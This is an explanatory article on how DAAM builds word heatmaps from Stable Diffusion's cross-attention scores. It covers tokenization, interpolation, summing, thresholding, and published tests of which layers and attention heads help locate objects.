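# Word heatmaps from cross-attention in Stable Diffusion

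## How Stable Diffusion connects words to places in an image

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate an image from a written description, called the prompt. The first versions were released publicly in August 2022 with their trained weights, so anyone with a good graphics card can run the model and record the numbers it computes. A word heatmap shows some of those numbers as a soft-edged overlay on the finished image. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", the heatmap for "hat" is bright where the model's calculations gave that word a lot of weight and dark where they gave it little. The bright area is usually over the hat. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this prompt to introduce DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), the first method to produce such a map for each word in Stable Diffusion.

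The numbers come from an operation called cross-attention. Their meaning depends on its inputs, so it helps to follow the monkey prompt through the model from the start.

### From prompt to picture

The prompt first goes to a text encoder, CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images to match captions with images. CLIP splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary has 49,152 entries in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. "Monkey", "with", "hat" and "walking" are common enough to get one token each, while a rarer word would be split into several. In *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023), Ding, Ding and colleagues describe the 77-slot sequence that Stable Diffusion receives: a start token, the words, an end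 token, and padding in any remaining slots. The monkey prompt fills four slots with words, and the special tokens (start, end and padding) fill the other 73.

For each slot the encoder produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. That context includes only the tokens before it, so the vector for "walking" may carry information about the monkey and the hat, while the vector for "monkey" contains nothing about the hat or the walking. The end token comes after all the words and can absorb information from the whole prompt, and CLIP's training uses its vector to represent the entire caption. Stable Diffusion passes on the full sequence of vectors instead of this single summary, which makes a separate heatmap per word possible. However, a heatmap labelled "walking" belongs to a vector that may also carry information about the earlier words.

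Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of an image, called the latent, rather than directly on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind the model, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder that compresses an image into this smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. The compression mostly drops detail that the eye would not notice. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group that developed the model, version 1 shrinks each side by a factor of 8, and each cell of the grid holds four numbers. A 512×512 image with three colour values per pixel thus becomes a 64×64 grid, with 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. The latent keeps the layout of the image, so its top left corner decodes to the image's top left corner, and each cell corresponds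 roughly to a block of 8×8 pixels. Heatmaps depend on this, because otherwise a cell's score could not be matched to a place in the image.

To draw the monkey, the program fills a latent with random numbers and passes it, with the 77 token vectors, to the denoising network, a U-Net. The U-Net predicts which part of the latent is noise. The program removes some of the predicted noise and repeats the procedure on the slightly cleaner latent at the next timestep. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive web page where non-experts can step through this loop. CompVis used 50 timesteps to evaluate version 1; Tang and colleagues used 30 for their experiments on version 2. After the last timestep, the decoder converts the latent into pixels. The random seed determines the initial noise, so the same prompt with a different seed can give a very different monkey.

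Training uses captioned images. Rombach and colleagues add known noise ε to the latent of an image and adjust the U-Net so that its prediction comes close to that noise. The quantity they minimise, averaged over many images, is

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε_θ is the U-Net's prediction, z_t is the noisy latent at timestep t, and τ(y) is the encoded caption. Nothing in this objective concerns location. A caption applies to the image as a whole, and nobody marks where the hat is. If the scores for "hat" end up on hats, that is because the association helped the U-Net to remove noise.

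### Cross-attention

The words enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, in which every image position takes in information from the tokens. The formula is the standard one for attention:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q holds the queries, one vector for each image position, which the layer computes from the U-Net's current numbers at that position. K and V hold the keys and values, one of each for every token, which the layer computes from the token vectors. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key vector, keeps these numbers in a manageable range. The softmax then raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total for that image position, so the scores for each position sum to 1. This gives a table of scores with one row per position and one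 column per token, 4,096 by 77 at the latent's full resolution. Multiplying the table by V gives each position an average of the token values, weighted by its scores.

Because the scores at each position sum to 1, a word's score also depends on how well the other tokens match that position. For example, suppose a prompt had only three tokens, the start token, "monkey" and "hat", and comparing them with a position on the monkey's forehead gave 2, 1 and 0. The softmax would turn these values into scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the value for "hat" changed, rising from 0 to 2, the scores would become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The score for "monkey" would drop by about a third, although the match between that word and the position had not changed.

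Each score is therefore a share of a fixed total, divided at every position among all the tokens, including the special ones. In the attention maps that Ding and colleagues print, the start token gets so much of the weight that its map is entirely white. The words' shares may be small everywhere, so a word's map is useful mainly for comparing one place with another. The scores in a column, such as the one for "hat", have no fixed total across the image.

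A heatmap starts with one of those columns. The 4,096 scores for "hat", arranged in a 64×64 grid, form a small map of the word. According to *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022), each cell is the weight of that token's value at that position. The map does not show the value itself. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise describes the attention map as relating a token to a region and the value as supplying the content. A token can therefore score high somewhere and still add little, if its value vector is small or repeats what other tokens already supply.

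Generating one image produces many of these tables. Each cross-attention layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and therefore its own scores. The layer joins the heads' outputs and passes them through one more learned step. The U-Net also works at several resolutions, first shrinking the latent and then enlarging it again. Tang and colleagues collected scores on grids of 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16, where each cell stands for a patch 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, respectively, and DAAM adds them all up. Every timestep produces a new set of scores. The U-Net also has self-attention layers, which use the same formula but take queries, keys and values all from the image positions. *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2024) describes self-attention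 as capturing how positions group into objects, without directly tying them to words. Self-attention can also pass what one position took from "hat" to other positions, and the cross-attention scores don't record this transfer.

### Two questions for one heatmap

Someone looking at the heatmap for "hat" might want to know where the hat appears (localization) or which parts of the image the word "hat" influenced (attribution). These questions are easy to confuse because, for a hat, the answers may look much the same.

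The standard test of localization compares the heatmap with a hand-drawn mask, a yes-or-no map of the pixels that belong to the monkey. A cutoff turns the heatmap into a mask too, by counting every pixel above a chosen fraction of the heatmap's maximum as monkey. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the hand-drawn mask covers 100 pixels, the heatmap's mask covers 80, and 60 pixels lie in both. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. This is a fairly strict score, since three quarters of the pixels in the heatmap's mask were right and they covered 60% of the monkey. A mask that fills the whole image includes every pixel of the monkey, but its IoU is only the fraction of the image that the monkey occupies. Papers often report the mean IoU over many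 cases, or mIoU, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Attribution has no such answer key. Lee and colleagues' tool includes a pair of prompts for a cute bunny, one with an added phrase specifying a Pixar character. Adding the phrase makes the bunny more cartoonish and its colours and textures more vivid, but its pose stays the same. The word "pixar" plainly affects the image, yet there is no obvious place to draw a mask for it. "Walking" in the monkey prompt is also hard to mask, though less so, since it could refer to the legs, the whole animal or the ground under it.

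Two experiments show the difference between localization, which finds what a word names in an image, and attribution, which finds what the word influenced. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues generated an image from "monkey with hat walking" and then computed a heatmap for "mouth". It lit up the monkey's mouth, even though the word was not in the prompt and so could not have influenced the image. Ding and colleagues set the scores of all the caption's words to zero during generation and kept only the start and end tokens. They report, with example images, that the quality of the results did not suffer, and conclude that the end token's vector is the main channel through which text controls the image. The word maps in that run were black because the scores were zero, but the words could still shape the picture because the text encoder had already mixed them into the end token.

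Tang and colleagues mainly ask how a word influences parts of a generated image, but their test against hand-drawn masks measures how well the heatmaps locate objects. A good score supports the claim about influence only if we assume that a noun acts mainly where its object appears. Later work has not closed this gap between location and influence. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) use DAAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They say attention maps are a useful signal for attribution but not true object masks, and they worry that people using their tool will take the maps as proof of cause.

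### Where the idea came from

Researchers were using attention scores as explanations before image generators used them. Language models compute attention between the words of a text, and Tang and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the language model BERT, by Kevin Clark and colleagues, as evidence that these scores indicate which words matter. They also quote Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, who disputed this practice the same year. Serrano and Smith argued that rankings based on gradients (how much the output changes when an attention score changes slightly) often predict a model's behaviour better than the size of the scores.

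Hertz and colleagues brought the idea to text-to-image diffusion in August 2022 with Prompt-to-Prompt, which they ran on Google's Imagen. They averaged the cross-attention maps for each word of a prompt and saw that the pixels of a bear were associated with the word "bear", and that the layout of the image was already settled in the early timesteps. They used these maps to edit images. Changing "lemon cake" to another kind of cake in the prompt normally gives a completely different picture, even with the same random seed. When they copied the attention maps from the first image into the generation of the second, the cake changed but the composition stayed the same. They could also scale the map for a single word, such as "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball", to make the ball more or less fluffy. The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) credits Prompt-to-Prompt with pioneering this kind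 of control.

Because these edits intervene on the maps, they are better evidence that the maps affect the image than a suggestive overlay is. The maps can even constrain shape too much. When the old maps were kept at every timestep, a prompt for a car could still produce a bicycle. But the edits show only what happens when someone changes the maps, so they don't establish that an unedited map marks everything its word affected.

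DAAM followed in October 2022, when Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) released the first version of their paper. They thought Prompt-to-Prompt had linked words to areas of the image but had not produced a single overall map for each word. They considered two more common ways to attribute an output to an input and found both impractical here. Gradients would need a separate backward pass through the network for every pixel at every timestep. The other method was to alter the prompt slightly and see what changed, but in their pilot experiments even minor alterations gave significantly different images. Attention scores were available because the model computes them anyway, and each one lies between 0 and 1.

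## How a word's heatmap is computed

Attention scores are normally discarded after the U-Net uses them, so a program has to copy them during image generation. Tang and colleagues published a Python library that does this. The user switches on a tracing function, generates an image, and requests the heatmap for a word such as "dog". Given the prompt "A dog running across the field.", the command-line version saves the image, the random seed and separate heatmap images for words such as "dog", "running" and "field".

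DAAM enlarges the recorded attention maps, adds them up and, if the user wants a yes-or-no mask, applies a cutoff. It requires no training and does not alter the image. Each step loses some information, and the cutoff can make a word with almost no attention appear to cover the whole picture.

### Collecting the maps

In the score tables for "monkey with hat walking", the first column is for the start token and the fourth is for "hat". To compute the heatmap for "hat", the program takes the fourth column from every attention head's table.

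Stable Diffusion 1 has 16 cross-attention layers, and each has 8 attention heads. As the U-Net shrinks the latent, it passes through two of these layers at each of the three larger grid sizes. One more layer works on the smallest grid, and then the U-Net passes through three at each of the larger sizes on the way back up. For a 512×512 image, one timestep gives these maps for a single word:

| Grid | Layers | Maps (8 per layer) | Image pixels per score |
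|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 5 | 40 | 64 |
| 32×32 | 5 | 40 | 256 |
| 16×16 | 5 | 40 | 1,024 |
| 8×8 | 1 | 8 | 4,096 |
| Total | 16 | 128 | |

At 128 maps per timestep, a run with 50 timesteps produces 6,400 maps for "hat", and a run with 30 produces 3,840. Tang and colleagues compared only the three larger grid sizes when they tested which ones help. Without the 8×8 layer, there are 120 maps per timestep, or 6,000 in a 50-step run.

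### Enlarging them

The maps come in different sizes, such as 16×16 and 64×64, so DAAM enlarges them all to the same size before adding them cell by cell. It uses bicubic interpolation, a common way to enlarge photographs, which makes the enlarged maps smooth instead of blocky. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the 16 nearest cells in the small map (a 4×4 block), and the closest cells get the most weight.

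Interpolation makes the map smoother but adds no detail. A 16×16 map contains 256 scores, and interpolation spreads them over 262,144 pixels. Each cell in that map is 32 pixels wide, so if the monkey's tail is 10 pixels wide, it shares a single score with whatever is next to it, and the map can't show where in the cell the tail runs. The 64×64 maps are finer, but they still have only one score for each block of 8×8 pixels. A crisp outline needs information from another source. In the supplement to *Open Vocabulary Attention Maps* (2024), Marcos-Manchón and colleagues resize their maps to 512×512, apply a cutoff, and then refine the mask using self-attention and a conditional random field, a method that moves the edges of a mask towards the edges in the picture.

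Bicubic interpolation can also produce values higher or lower than any of the original scores, because some of the 16 weights are negative. In a common version of the formula, a point halfway between two cells in a row gets 9/16 of each neighbour's score and −1/16 of the score of the next cell out on each side. If four cells in a row have scores of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the midpoint gets 0.9. If the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, it gets −0.05. Tang and colleagues describe the finished heatmap as positive, but this kind of interpolation does not strictly guarantee that. In a sum of thousands of maps, these errors are probably too small to notice.

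A more serious assumption is that a cell in the top left of a small map corresponds to the top left of the picture. Tang and colleagues justify this by noting that the U-Net and the decoder are built from convolutions, which combine only neighbouring cells. This is a good reason to expect positions to line up roughly. But self-attention layers can combine distant cells, so some of what "hat" contributed to one cell may have ended up elsewhere.

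The first version of the paper, from October 2022, used a different formula for this step. Tang and colleagues divided each score evenly among the cells it covered in the larger grid. When a 16×16 map grows to 64×64, each cell becomes a 4×4 block, and each cell in the block gets a sixteenth of the original score. A 16×16 map then counts only a sixteenth as much at any given pixel as a 64×64 map with the same scores. They mentioned bicubic interpolation as an option for smoother maps, but it also keeps the scores near their original values, so the two maps count equally. The published method uses bicubic interpolation and therefore gives coarse maps much more weight than the first version did.

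### Adding them up

Once all the maps have the same size, DAAM adds them pixel by pixel. With slightly simplified notation, the heatmap D for word k at pixel (x, y) is

D_k[x, y] = Σ_{i, j, ℓ} ( F↓_{i, j, ℓ, k}[x, y] + F↑_{i, j, ℓ, k}[x, y] )

Here F is an enlarged map, i is the layer, j the timestep and ℓ the attention head. The downward arrow marks maps from the half of the U-Net that shrinks the latent, and the upward arrow marks maps from the half that enlarges it.

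Every map has the same weight in this sum. An attention head whose scores for "hat" closely follow the hat counts as much as one whose scores are nearly the same everywhere, and the first timestep, when the latent is almost pure noise, counts as much as the last. The sum also doesn't show when a pixel received its scores. A pixel where "hat" scored 0.1 in one attention head at all 50 timesteps gets 5 from that head, and so does a pixel where it scored 0.5 at ten timesteps and 0 at the rest. Tests by Tang and colleagues suggest that including all the timesteps and grid sizes improves the match with hand-drawn masks, but the separate scores still can't be recovered from the sum.

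Dividing a word's total by the number of maps gives the average share of attention that the word received at that pixel. This works because the scores of the 77 tokens, including the special ones, add up to 1 at each position, and they still do after bicubic interpolation because the interpolation weights also add up to 1. The totals for all 77 tokens at any pixel therefore add up to the number of maps. In a run with 6,400 maps, a total of 640 means 10%. If all tokens had equal shares, each would get about 1.3%, or a total of about 83. Comparing a word's total with this baseline helps show whether the word got much attention at all, but the comparison is no longer possible after the next step.

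### From heatmap to mask

To get a mask, DAAM compares each pixel with the highest value in the same heatmap:

M_k[x, y] = 1 if D_k[x, y] ≥ τ · max D_k, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ is a number between 0 and 1, and max D_k is the largest value in the word's heatmap. Tang and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and settled on 0.4. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues adopted this value for ordinary words in *Open Vocabulary Attention Maps*.

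Suppose a run produced only two maps for the word "cat", and each has just four cells after enlargement. With a semicolon between the top row and the bottom row, the maps and their sum are

[0.6, 0.2; 0.1, 0.1] + [0.4, 0.3; 0.1, 0.0] = [1.0, 0.5; 0.2, 0.1]

The highest value is 1.0, so with τ = 0.4 the cutoff is 0.4. Only the two cells in the top row pass. According to this mask, the cat is in the top half of the picture.

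Now take a comma in the same prompt, whose two maps add up to

[0.020, 0.020; 0.010, 0.015]

The comma's highest total is 0.020, one fiftieth of the cat's, so its cutoff is 0.008. All four cells pass, and the comma's mask covers the entire picture, twice as much as the cat's. Yet averaged over the two maps, the comma got at most 1% of the attention in any cell, less than the 1.3% it would have had in an equal split among all 77 tokens. With the cat's cutoff of 0.4 for both words, the comma's mask would be empty.

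The comma gets the larger mask because the rule depends only on the shape of a heatmap. Multiplying all the comma's values by 50 also multiplies the cutoff by 50, so the mask stays the same. A nearly flat heatmap gives a large mask and a sharply peaked one gives a small mask, whatever the amount of attention. If a word's scores are all zero, the mask is the whole image, because 0 ≥ 0.4 × 0. The brightest pixel always meets the cutoff, so a mask is never empty, and DAAM will draw one for "hat" even if the model leaves the hat out of the picture.

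A single bright spot can also shrink a mask. If the cat's top left cell rose from 1.0 to 1.5, the cutoff would rise to 0.6, and the top right cell would drop out of the mask even though its total was still 0.5.

Colour overlays have the same problem when the program stretches each heatmap to use the full range of colours. The comma's 0.020 then looks as bright as the cat's 1.0. Tang and colleagues do this for a set of example maps, and they warn in the caption that each image has its own scale and that the comma's actual values are weak. A reader can't tell this from the colours alone. Printing the highest value or the average share of attention beside each map would help. Some segmentation methods rescale the words against one another before comparing them.

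These masks can easily mislead, and the October 2022 version contains an example. Tang and colleagues generated 500 images from captions in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, and made a heatmap for every token. They defined the intensity of a part of speech as the fraction of the image that its masks covered at τ = 0.4. Punctuation and conjunctions such as "and" covered 37–44% of the image on average, numerals and determiners such as "a" covered 16–19%, and all other parts of speech covered 28–32%. They concluded that punctuation and conjunctions influence the image most. They also linked the low figure for numerals to Stable Diffusion's difficulty with counting, citing a prompt for two laptops that produced four.

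These percentages can't support either conclusion, because they measure how evenly a word's attention is spread, not how much attention there is. We would expect a large mask for a comma if its scores were tiny and nearly uniform. A small mask for "two" means its scores were concentrated in a small area, where they could be high. Stable Diffusion may well give numerals too little attention, but showing this would require each word's total attention. The published version omits the percentages, and in it Tang and colleagues suggest that punctuation may carry little meaning and spread its attention broadly, which fits better with a comma whose scores are low.

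### What the code has to decide

The formulas leave some choices to the programmer. A modified attention file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, shows some of them. The file does not mention DAAM but is probably based on an early version of it, because it records cross-attention scores during generation and offers both ways of enlarging them, bicubic interpolation and even division. It also differs from the published method in ways that can change a heatmap.

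The formula uses k to index words, but the U-Net receives tokens, and the text encoder splits some words into several tokens. The paper gives no rule for combining the heatmaps of a split word's tokens. The Hugging Face file returns a separate heatmap for each token slot, so the user has to decide whether and how to combine those of a split word.

Adding a word's token heatmaps gives the same mask as averaging them, because the two results differ only by a constant factor and the cutoff scales with it. Using only one token's heatmap can give a very different mask. Suppose an unusual animal name has two tokens, with heatmaps [0.2, 0.1; 0.1, 0.1] and [0.8, 0.2; 0.1, 0.1]. Their sum is [1.0, 0.3; 0.2, 0.2], and τ = 0.4 keeps only the top left cell. The first token alone has a cutoff of 0.08, which keeps all four cells. Such a difference is plausible in practice, since a token's vector reflects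 only the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can represent the whole name. Adding and averaging do give different results when we compare the brightness of two words, because the sum for a two-token word is the total attention to both tokens, which is twice the average.

Then there is classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making the image follow the prompt more closely. At each timestep, the U-Net predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program combines the two predictions as

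ε = ε_empty + g · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

where g sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference. Tang and colleagues used the default value of 7.5. The multiplication happens after the U-Net has finished, so it does not show up in any attention score. A word with a modest score can still have a large effect if it changes the prediction in a direction that guidance then magnifies.

Both passes produce attention scores, but the fourth slot holds "hat" in the monkey prompt and only padding in the empty prompt. A heatmap for "hat" should therefore use only the pass with the monkey prompt. The Hugging Face file does not separate the two passes. Programs usually run them together as a batch, and the file then treats the extra scores like those of additional attention heads and adds them all up. In Stable Diffusion 1, this sums 256 maps per timestep, half of which come from the empty prompt.

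The extra maps can change the mask even if they are flat. If the pass with the empty prompt added 0.4 to each cell of the cat's heatmap, the totals would become [1.4, 0.9; 0.6, 0.5]. The cutoff would rise only to 0.56, so the bottom left cell, at 0.6, would now count as cat. Adding the same amount to every cell brings all the values closer to the maximum in relative terms, so the mask tends to grow.

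It often makes no difference whether the program adds or averages the maps. Averaging all 6,400 maps divides every pixel by 6,400, which changes neither the mask nor a stretched colour overlay. The choice matters when a program averages some of the maps first. The Hugging Face file averages the layers that share a grid size, then adds up the results across grid sizes, attention heads and timesteps. In Stable Diffusion 1, this combines the five layers at 64×64 into one average, while the single 8×8 layer supplies a quarter of the total weight, compared with a sixteenth if all 16 layers counted equally. Each score in the 8×8 layer covers a block of 64×64 pixels, so the heatmap will usually be blurrier. The file also resizes every map to 55×55, slightly smaller than the finest grid, which loses a little of the finest detail.

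Two programs can both sum cross-attention over heads, layers and timesteps and still produce different masks for the same word in the same picture. Anyone comparing published heatmaps needs to know which layers each program included, how it weighted them and whether it left out the pass with the empty prompt.

### Why DAAM uses attention at all

These problems raise the question of whether Tang and colleagues were right to reject gradients and changes to the prompt, which measure a word's influence more directly. Both of their objections were practical.

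For a word heatmap, a gradient would measure how much a pixel's colour changes when the word's vector changes slightly. Neural network software computes gradients with a backward pass, which starts from one output number and works back through the network to all the inputs. This is efficient in training, where there is one number to improve and many weights to adjust. A heatmap has few words and many pixels, so it would need a separate pass for each pixel at each timestep. For a 512×512 image and the 30 timesteps that Tang and colleagues used, that is 262,144 × 30, or almost 7.9 million passes. DAAM needs only the attention scores from a single ordinary run.

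This is a strong argument against computing a full-resolution gradient map for every picture, but a weaker one against gradients in general. A map with one value per latent cell would cut the count to 4,096 × 30 = 122,880. Another option is to add up the pixels of the hat and measure how each word affects that total. Both shortcuts would give less detail, but they could be used to check a few heatmaps. Tang and colleagues answer Serrano and Smith's objection by calling attention the most feasible option. That claim is about the computation required, which has no bearing on whether attention scores are accurate.

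The other method, perturbation, changes the prompt. To find the influence of "hat", one could generate the monkey again from the same random seed without that word and mark the pixels that changed. This comes closest to what most people mean by influence, but the resulting map would be hard to read. Tang and colleagues don't report how many prompts they tried in their pilot experiments or how they measured the difference between images, but the cake example from Hertz and colleagues also suggests that such a map would be hard to read.

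Removing "hat" from the prompt also changes the vectors of the words after it, so the U-Net makes a slightly different prediction at the first timestep. The next timestep starts from the resulting latent, so the differences can build up. By the end, the monkey may have moved, and a comparison of the two pictures would mark the monkey's old and new positions and much of the background.

That result is useless for locating the hat, and the attention heatmap is clearly better for that purpose. But the result may be correct as a map of what the word "hat" influenced. If removing the word rearranges the picture, then the word affected the whole picture, and a heatmap that is bright only over the hat leaves out most of that effect.

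## Which layers, timesteps and attention heads matter

DAAM weights all layers, timesteps and attention heads equally, but tests on Stable Diffusion 1 suggest that many of the maps it combines don't help. For locating objects, the 16×16 layers alone do about as well as all the layers together, and a quarter of the attention heads may do slightly better than the full set. The case for keeping all the timesteps is stronger, although summing them hides how a word's attention moved while the image was forming.

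### Layers

Tang and colleagues tested their sum in 2023 by leaving parts of it out. They generated images from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn masks. They started with the 16×16 maps, then added the 32×32 maps and finally the 64×64 maps, and also tested the reverse order. They did the same with the 30 timesteps, starting with only the first few or the last few and adding more. They plot the results without listing the scores, and conclude that all layers and timesteps improve the match with the masks.

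Adding grid sizes one at a time, starting from either the smallest or the largest, covers only five of the seven possible combinations of three sizes. It leaves out the 32×32 maps alone and the 16×16 and 64×64 maps together. Without that pair, the test can't show whether the 32×32 maps add anything to the sum of the other two.

In 2024, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested all seven combinations on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One of their datasets has 600 images from simple prompts, "A photograph of a" followed by one of 20 kinds of object. The other uses 1,100 COCO captions, which give more complicated scenes. These are the mIoU scores for heatmaps of the object's name:

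| Grids in the sum | Simple prompts | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 40.2 | 26.2 |
| 32×32 | 30.5 | 16.1 |
| 16×16 | 71.5 | 57.0 |
| 64×64 and 32×32 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| 64×64 and 16×16 | 70.5 | 60.3 |
| 32×32 and 16×16 | 67.0 | 53.5 |
| All three | 70.4 | 58.2 |

For this model, the 16×16 maps alone beat the full sum on the simple prompts and come within 1.2 points of it on the captions. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues suggest this is because the deeper layers of the U-Net mainly process meaning. The 32×32 maps do worst alone, and adding them to any combination that includes the 16×16 maps lowers both scores.

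However, these scores are for finished masks, after post-processing with 64×64 self-attention maps and an edge adjustment. When all three grids were summed, post-processing raised the score from 66.2 to 70.4 on the simple prompts and from 48.4 to 58.2 on the captions. Those gains are much larger than the gap between the 16×16 maps and the full sum. Post-processing also adds the fine detail that a 16×16 map lacks, so it probably helps the coarse maps most. The table is therefore weak evidence that a raw heatmap would look as good without its finer layers.

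The queries in the 32×32 layers evidently contain the object's location, and these layers score low because the key for the object's ordinary name matches those queries poorly. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also replaced the name with a token vector tuned on one annotated image for each kind of object. With the tuned vectors, the 32×32 maps alone scored 71.7 on the simple prompts and 56.0 on the captions. The cutoff was also higher, at 0.8 instead of 0.4, but changing the cutoff can't separate an object from its surroundings if the maps don't distinguish them.

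Layers with the same grid size can also produce different maps for the same word. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) compares five 16×16 layers on a picture of a sports court. In one layer, the map for "people" covers the person on the court, and in another it covers the people sitting on the left. Summing the maps has an advantage here, since neither one covers all the people. The map for "racquets" is accurate in two layers but falls on the net in the other three.

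A compromise is to keep all the layers but give them different weights. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raised the mIoU on real photographs from 44.3 with equal weights to 51.1 with hand-tuned weights and 52.1 with automatic ones.

### Finding the attention heads for a concept

The attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1 may respond to quite different things. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how relevant each of the model's 128 heads is to 34 visual concepts, such as animals, colours and materials. For each concept, they used the language model GPT-4o to list ten words, then computed a head relevance vector, which contains one relevance score for each head.

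To get these numbers, they generated 2,100 images from varied prompts. At each of the 50 timesteps, their program went through the attention heads and did the following for each one:

1. It drew one word at random for every concept, such as "dog" for animals and "red" for colours, and encoded each word separately with CLIP.
2. It turned the words into keys using that attention head's own weights, and left out the special tokens.
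3. It compared these keys with the queries from the unfinished image and applied the softmax across the words.
4. It averaged each word's scores over all image positions and gave one vote to the concept with the highest average.

The image depends only on its own prompt, not on the sampled words. Each attention head contributes 2,100 × 50 = 105,000 votes. Its entry in the vector for animals is the number of those votes that went to animals, rescaled so that the vector's 128 entries add up to 128. An entry above 1 therefore means that the attention head is more relevant to animals than average.

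Park and colleagues count votes instead of adding up scores because attention heads work on different scales. Before the softmax, the numbers in one head are on average 8.1 times as large as those in another. Suppose only two concepts compete, and the score for animals is higher by 4 in one head and by 0.5 in another. After the softmax, animals score 0.98 in the first head and 0.62 in the second, but each head counts as one vote for animals.

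DAAM adds up scores from different attention heads, so the difference in scale should affect its heatmaps. A head with large numbers tends to produce a map with strong contrasts, while one with small numbers tends to produce a nearly flat map. Adding a flat map raises every pixel by about the same amount and hardly changes the pattern. Heads with equal weights in the formula can therefore have very unequal effects on where the heatmap is bright.

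A vote for animals shows that an animal word matched the queries in that attention head, but not that the head helps to draw animals. To test whether it does, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention heads' scores for the prompt's words by −2, one head after another. This is a drastic change, because attention scores are never negative in normal use. An object made of copper lost its copper look after 11 heads when they began with those most relevant to materials, but only after 71 when they began with the least relevant.

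They repeated this for several concepts and used CLIP to measure how well the images still matched the concept's words. Their summary score is the gap between the two orders' results, and a larger gap means a better ranking of the attention heads. The score averaged 10.1 over six concepts, compared with 0.6 for random rankings. The advantage was less clear for materials, where one of the three random rankings scored 5.9, close to the head relevance vector's 6.6. For facial expressions, in tests on Stable Diffusion XL, the order made no meaningful difference.

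The vectors can also correct a misread word. For example, "Apple" in a prompt about an electronic device may produce a fruit. Park and colleagues strengthened the word in the attention heads relevant to brand logos and weakened it in those relevant to fruit. Across ten such prompts with ten seeds each, this kind of adjustment cut the share of images that human raters judged misinterpretations from 63.0% to 15.9%. Together with the copper test, this is good evidence that some attention heads affect some concepts more than others.

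### Averaging only the relevant attention heads

If some attention heads have little to do with animals, leaving them out might improve the heatmap for "monkey". Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They averaged the maps from only the 30 attention heads most relevant to animals and otherwise followed DAAM. Their test used ten prompts of the form "photo of a monkey", with ten images for each. The mIoU depends on the threshold τ and on how many attention heads they kept:

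| Attention heads | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9 | 75.4 | 62.6 |
| 20 most relevant | 74.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| 30 most relevant | 77.0 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7 | 74.1 | 63.2 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

At DAAM's usual threshold of 0.4, the 30 most relevant attention heads score 77.7 and the 30 least relevant score 61.7. This 16-point gap supports the idea that the vectors identify attention heads that follow animals more closely. But even the least relevant heads reach 66.5 at the lowest threshold, so they are still useful for finding an animal in a simple picture.

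The improvement over DAAM is much less certain. It is only about 2 points at τ = 0.4, and Park and colleagues chose 30 attention heads by comparing 20, 30 and 40 on the same 100 test images, which makes the chosen setting look better than it would on new images. With 20 heads, the method does worse than DAAM at every threshold. With 40, it does worse at 0.4 but better at 0.3 and 0.5. The method does better when each version is compared at its own best threshold, since 40 heads then reach 76.7 against DAAM's 75.4, but 20 heads still fall short.

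The test images are also easy. Each has a single animal and a very short prompt, so they don't cover crowded scenes or words such as "walking". The reference masks came from Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation tool, so a heatmap loses points wherever it disagrees with Grounded-SAM, even if the heatmap is right. This probably matters little for a clear photo of one cow, but it could affect a difference as small as 2 points.

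The gain may also come partly from picking a good grid size. The 16×16 layers did best in the tests by Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, and many of the 30 attention heads selected by Park and colleagues could be in those layers. Park and colleagues don't report which layers the heads belong to. Comparing the selected heads with 30 random ones from the same layers would settle this. Weights that ignore the concept seem to help less. When Meng and colleagues weighted attention heads by their contribution to the layer's output, the score on real photographs rose only from 44.3 to 44.8 with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

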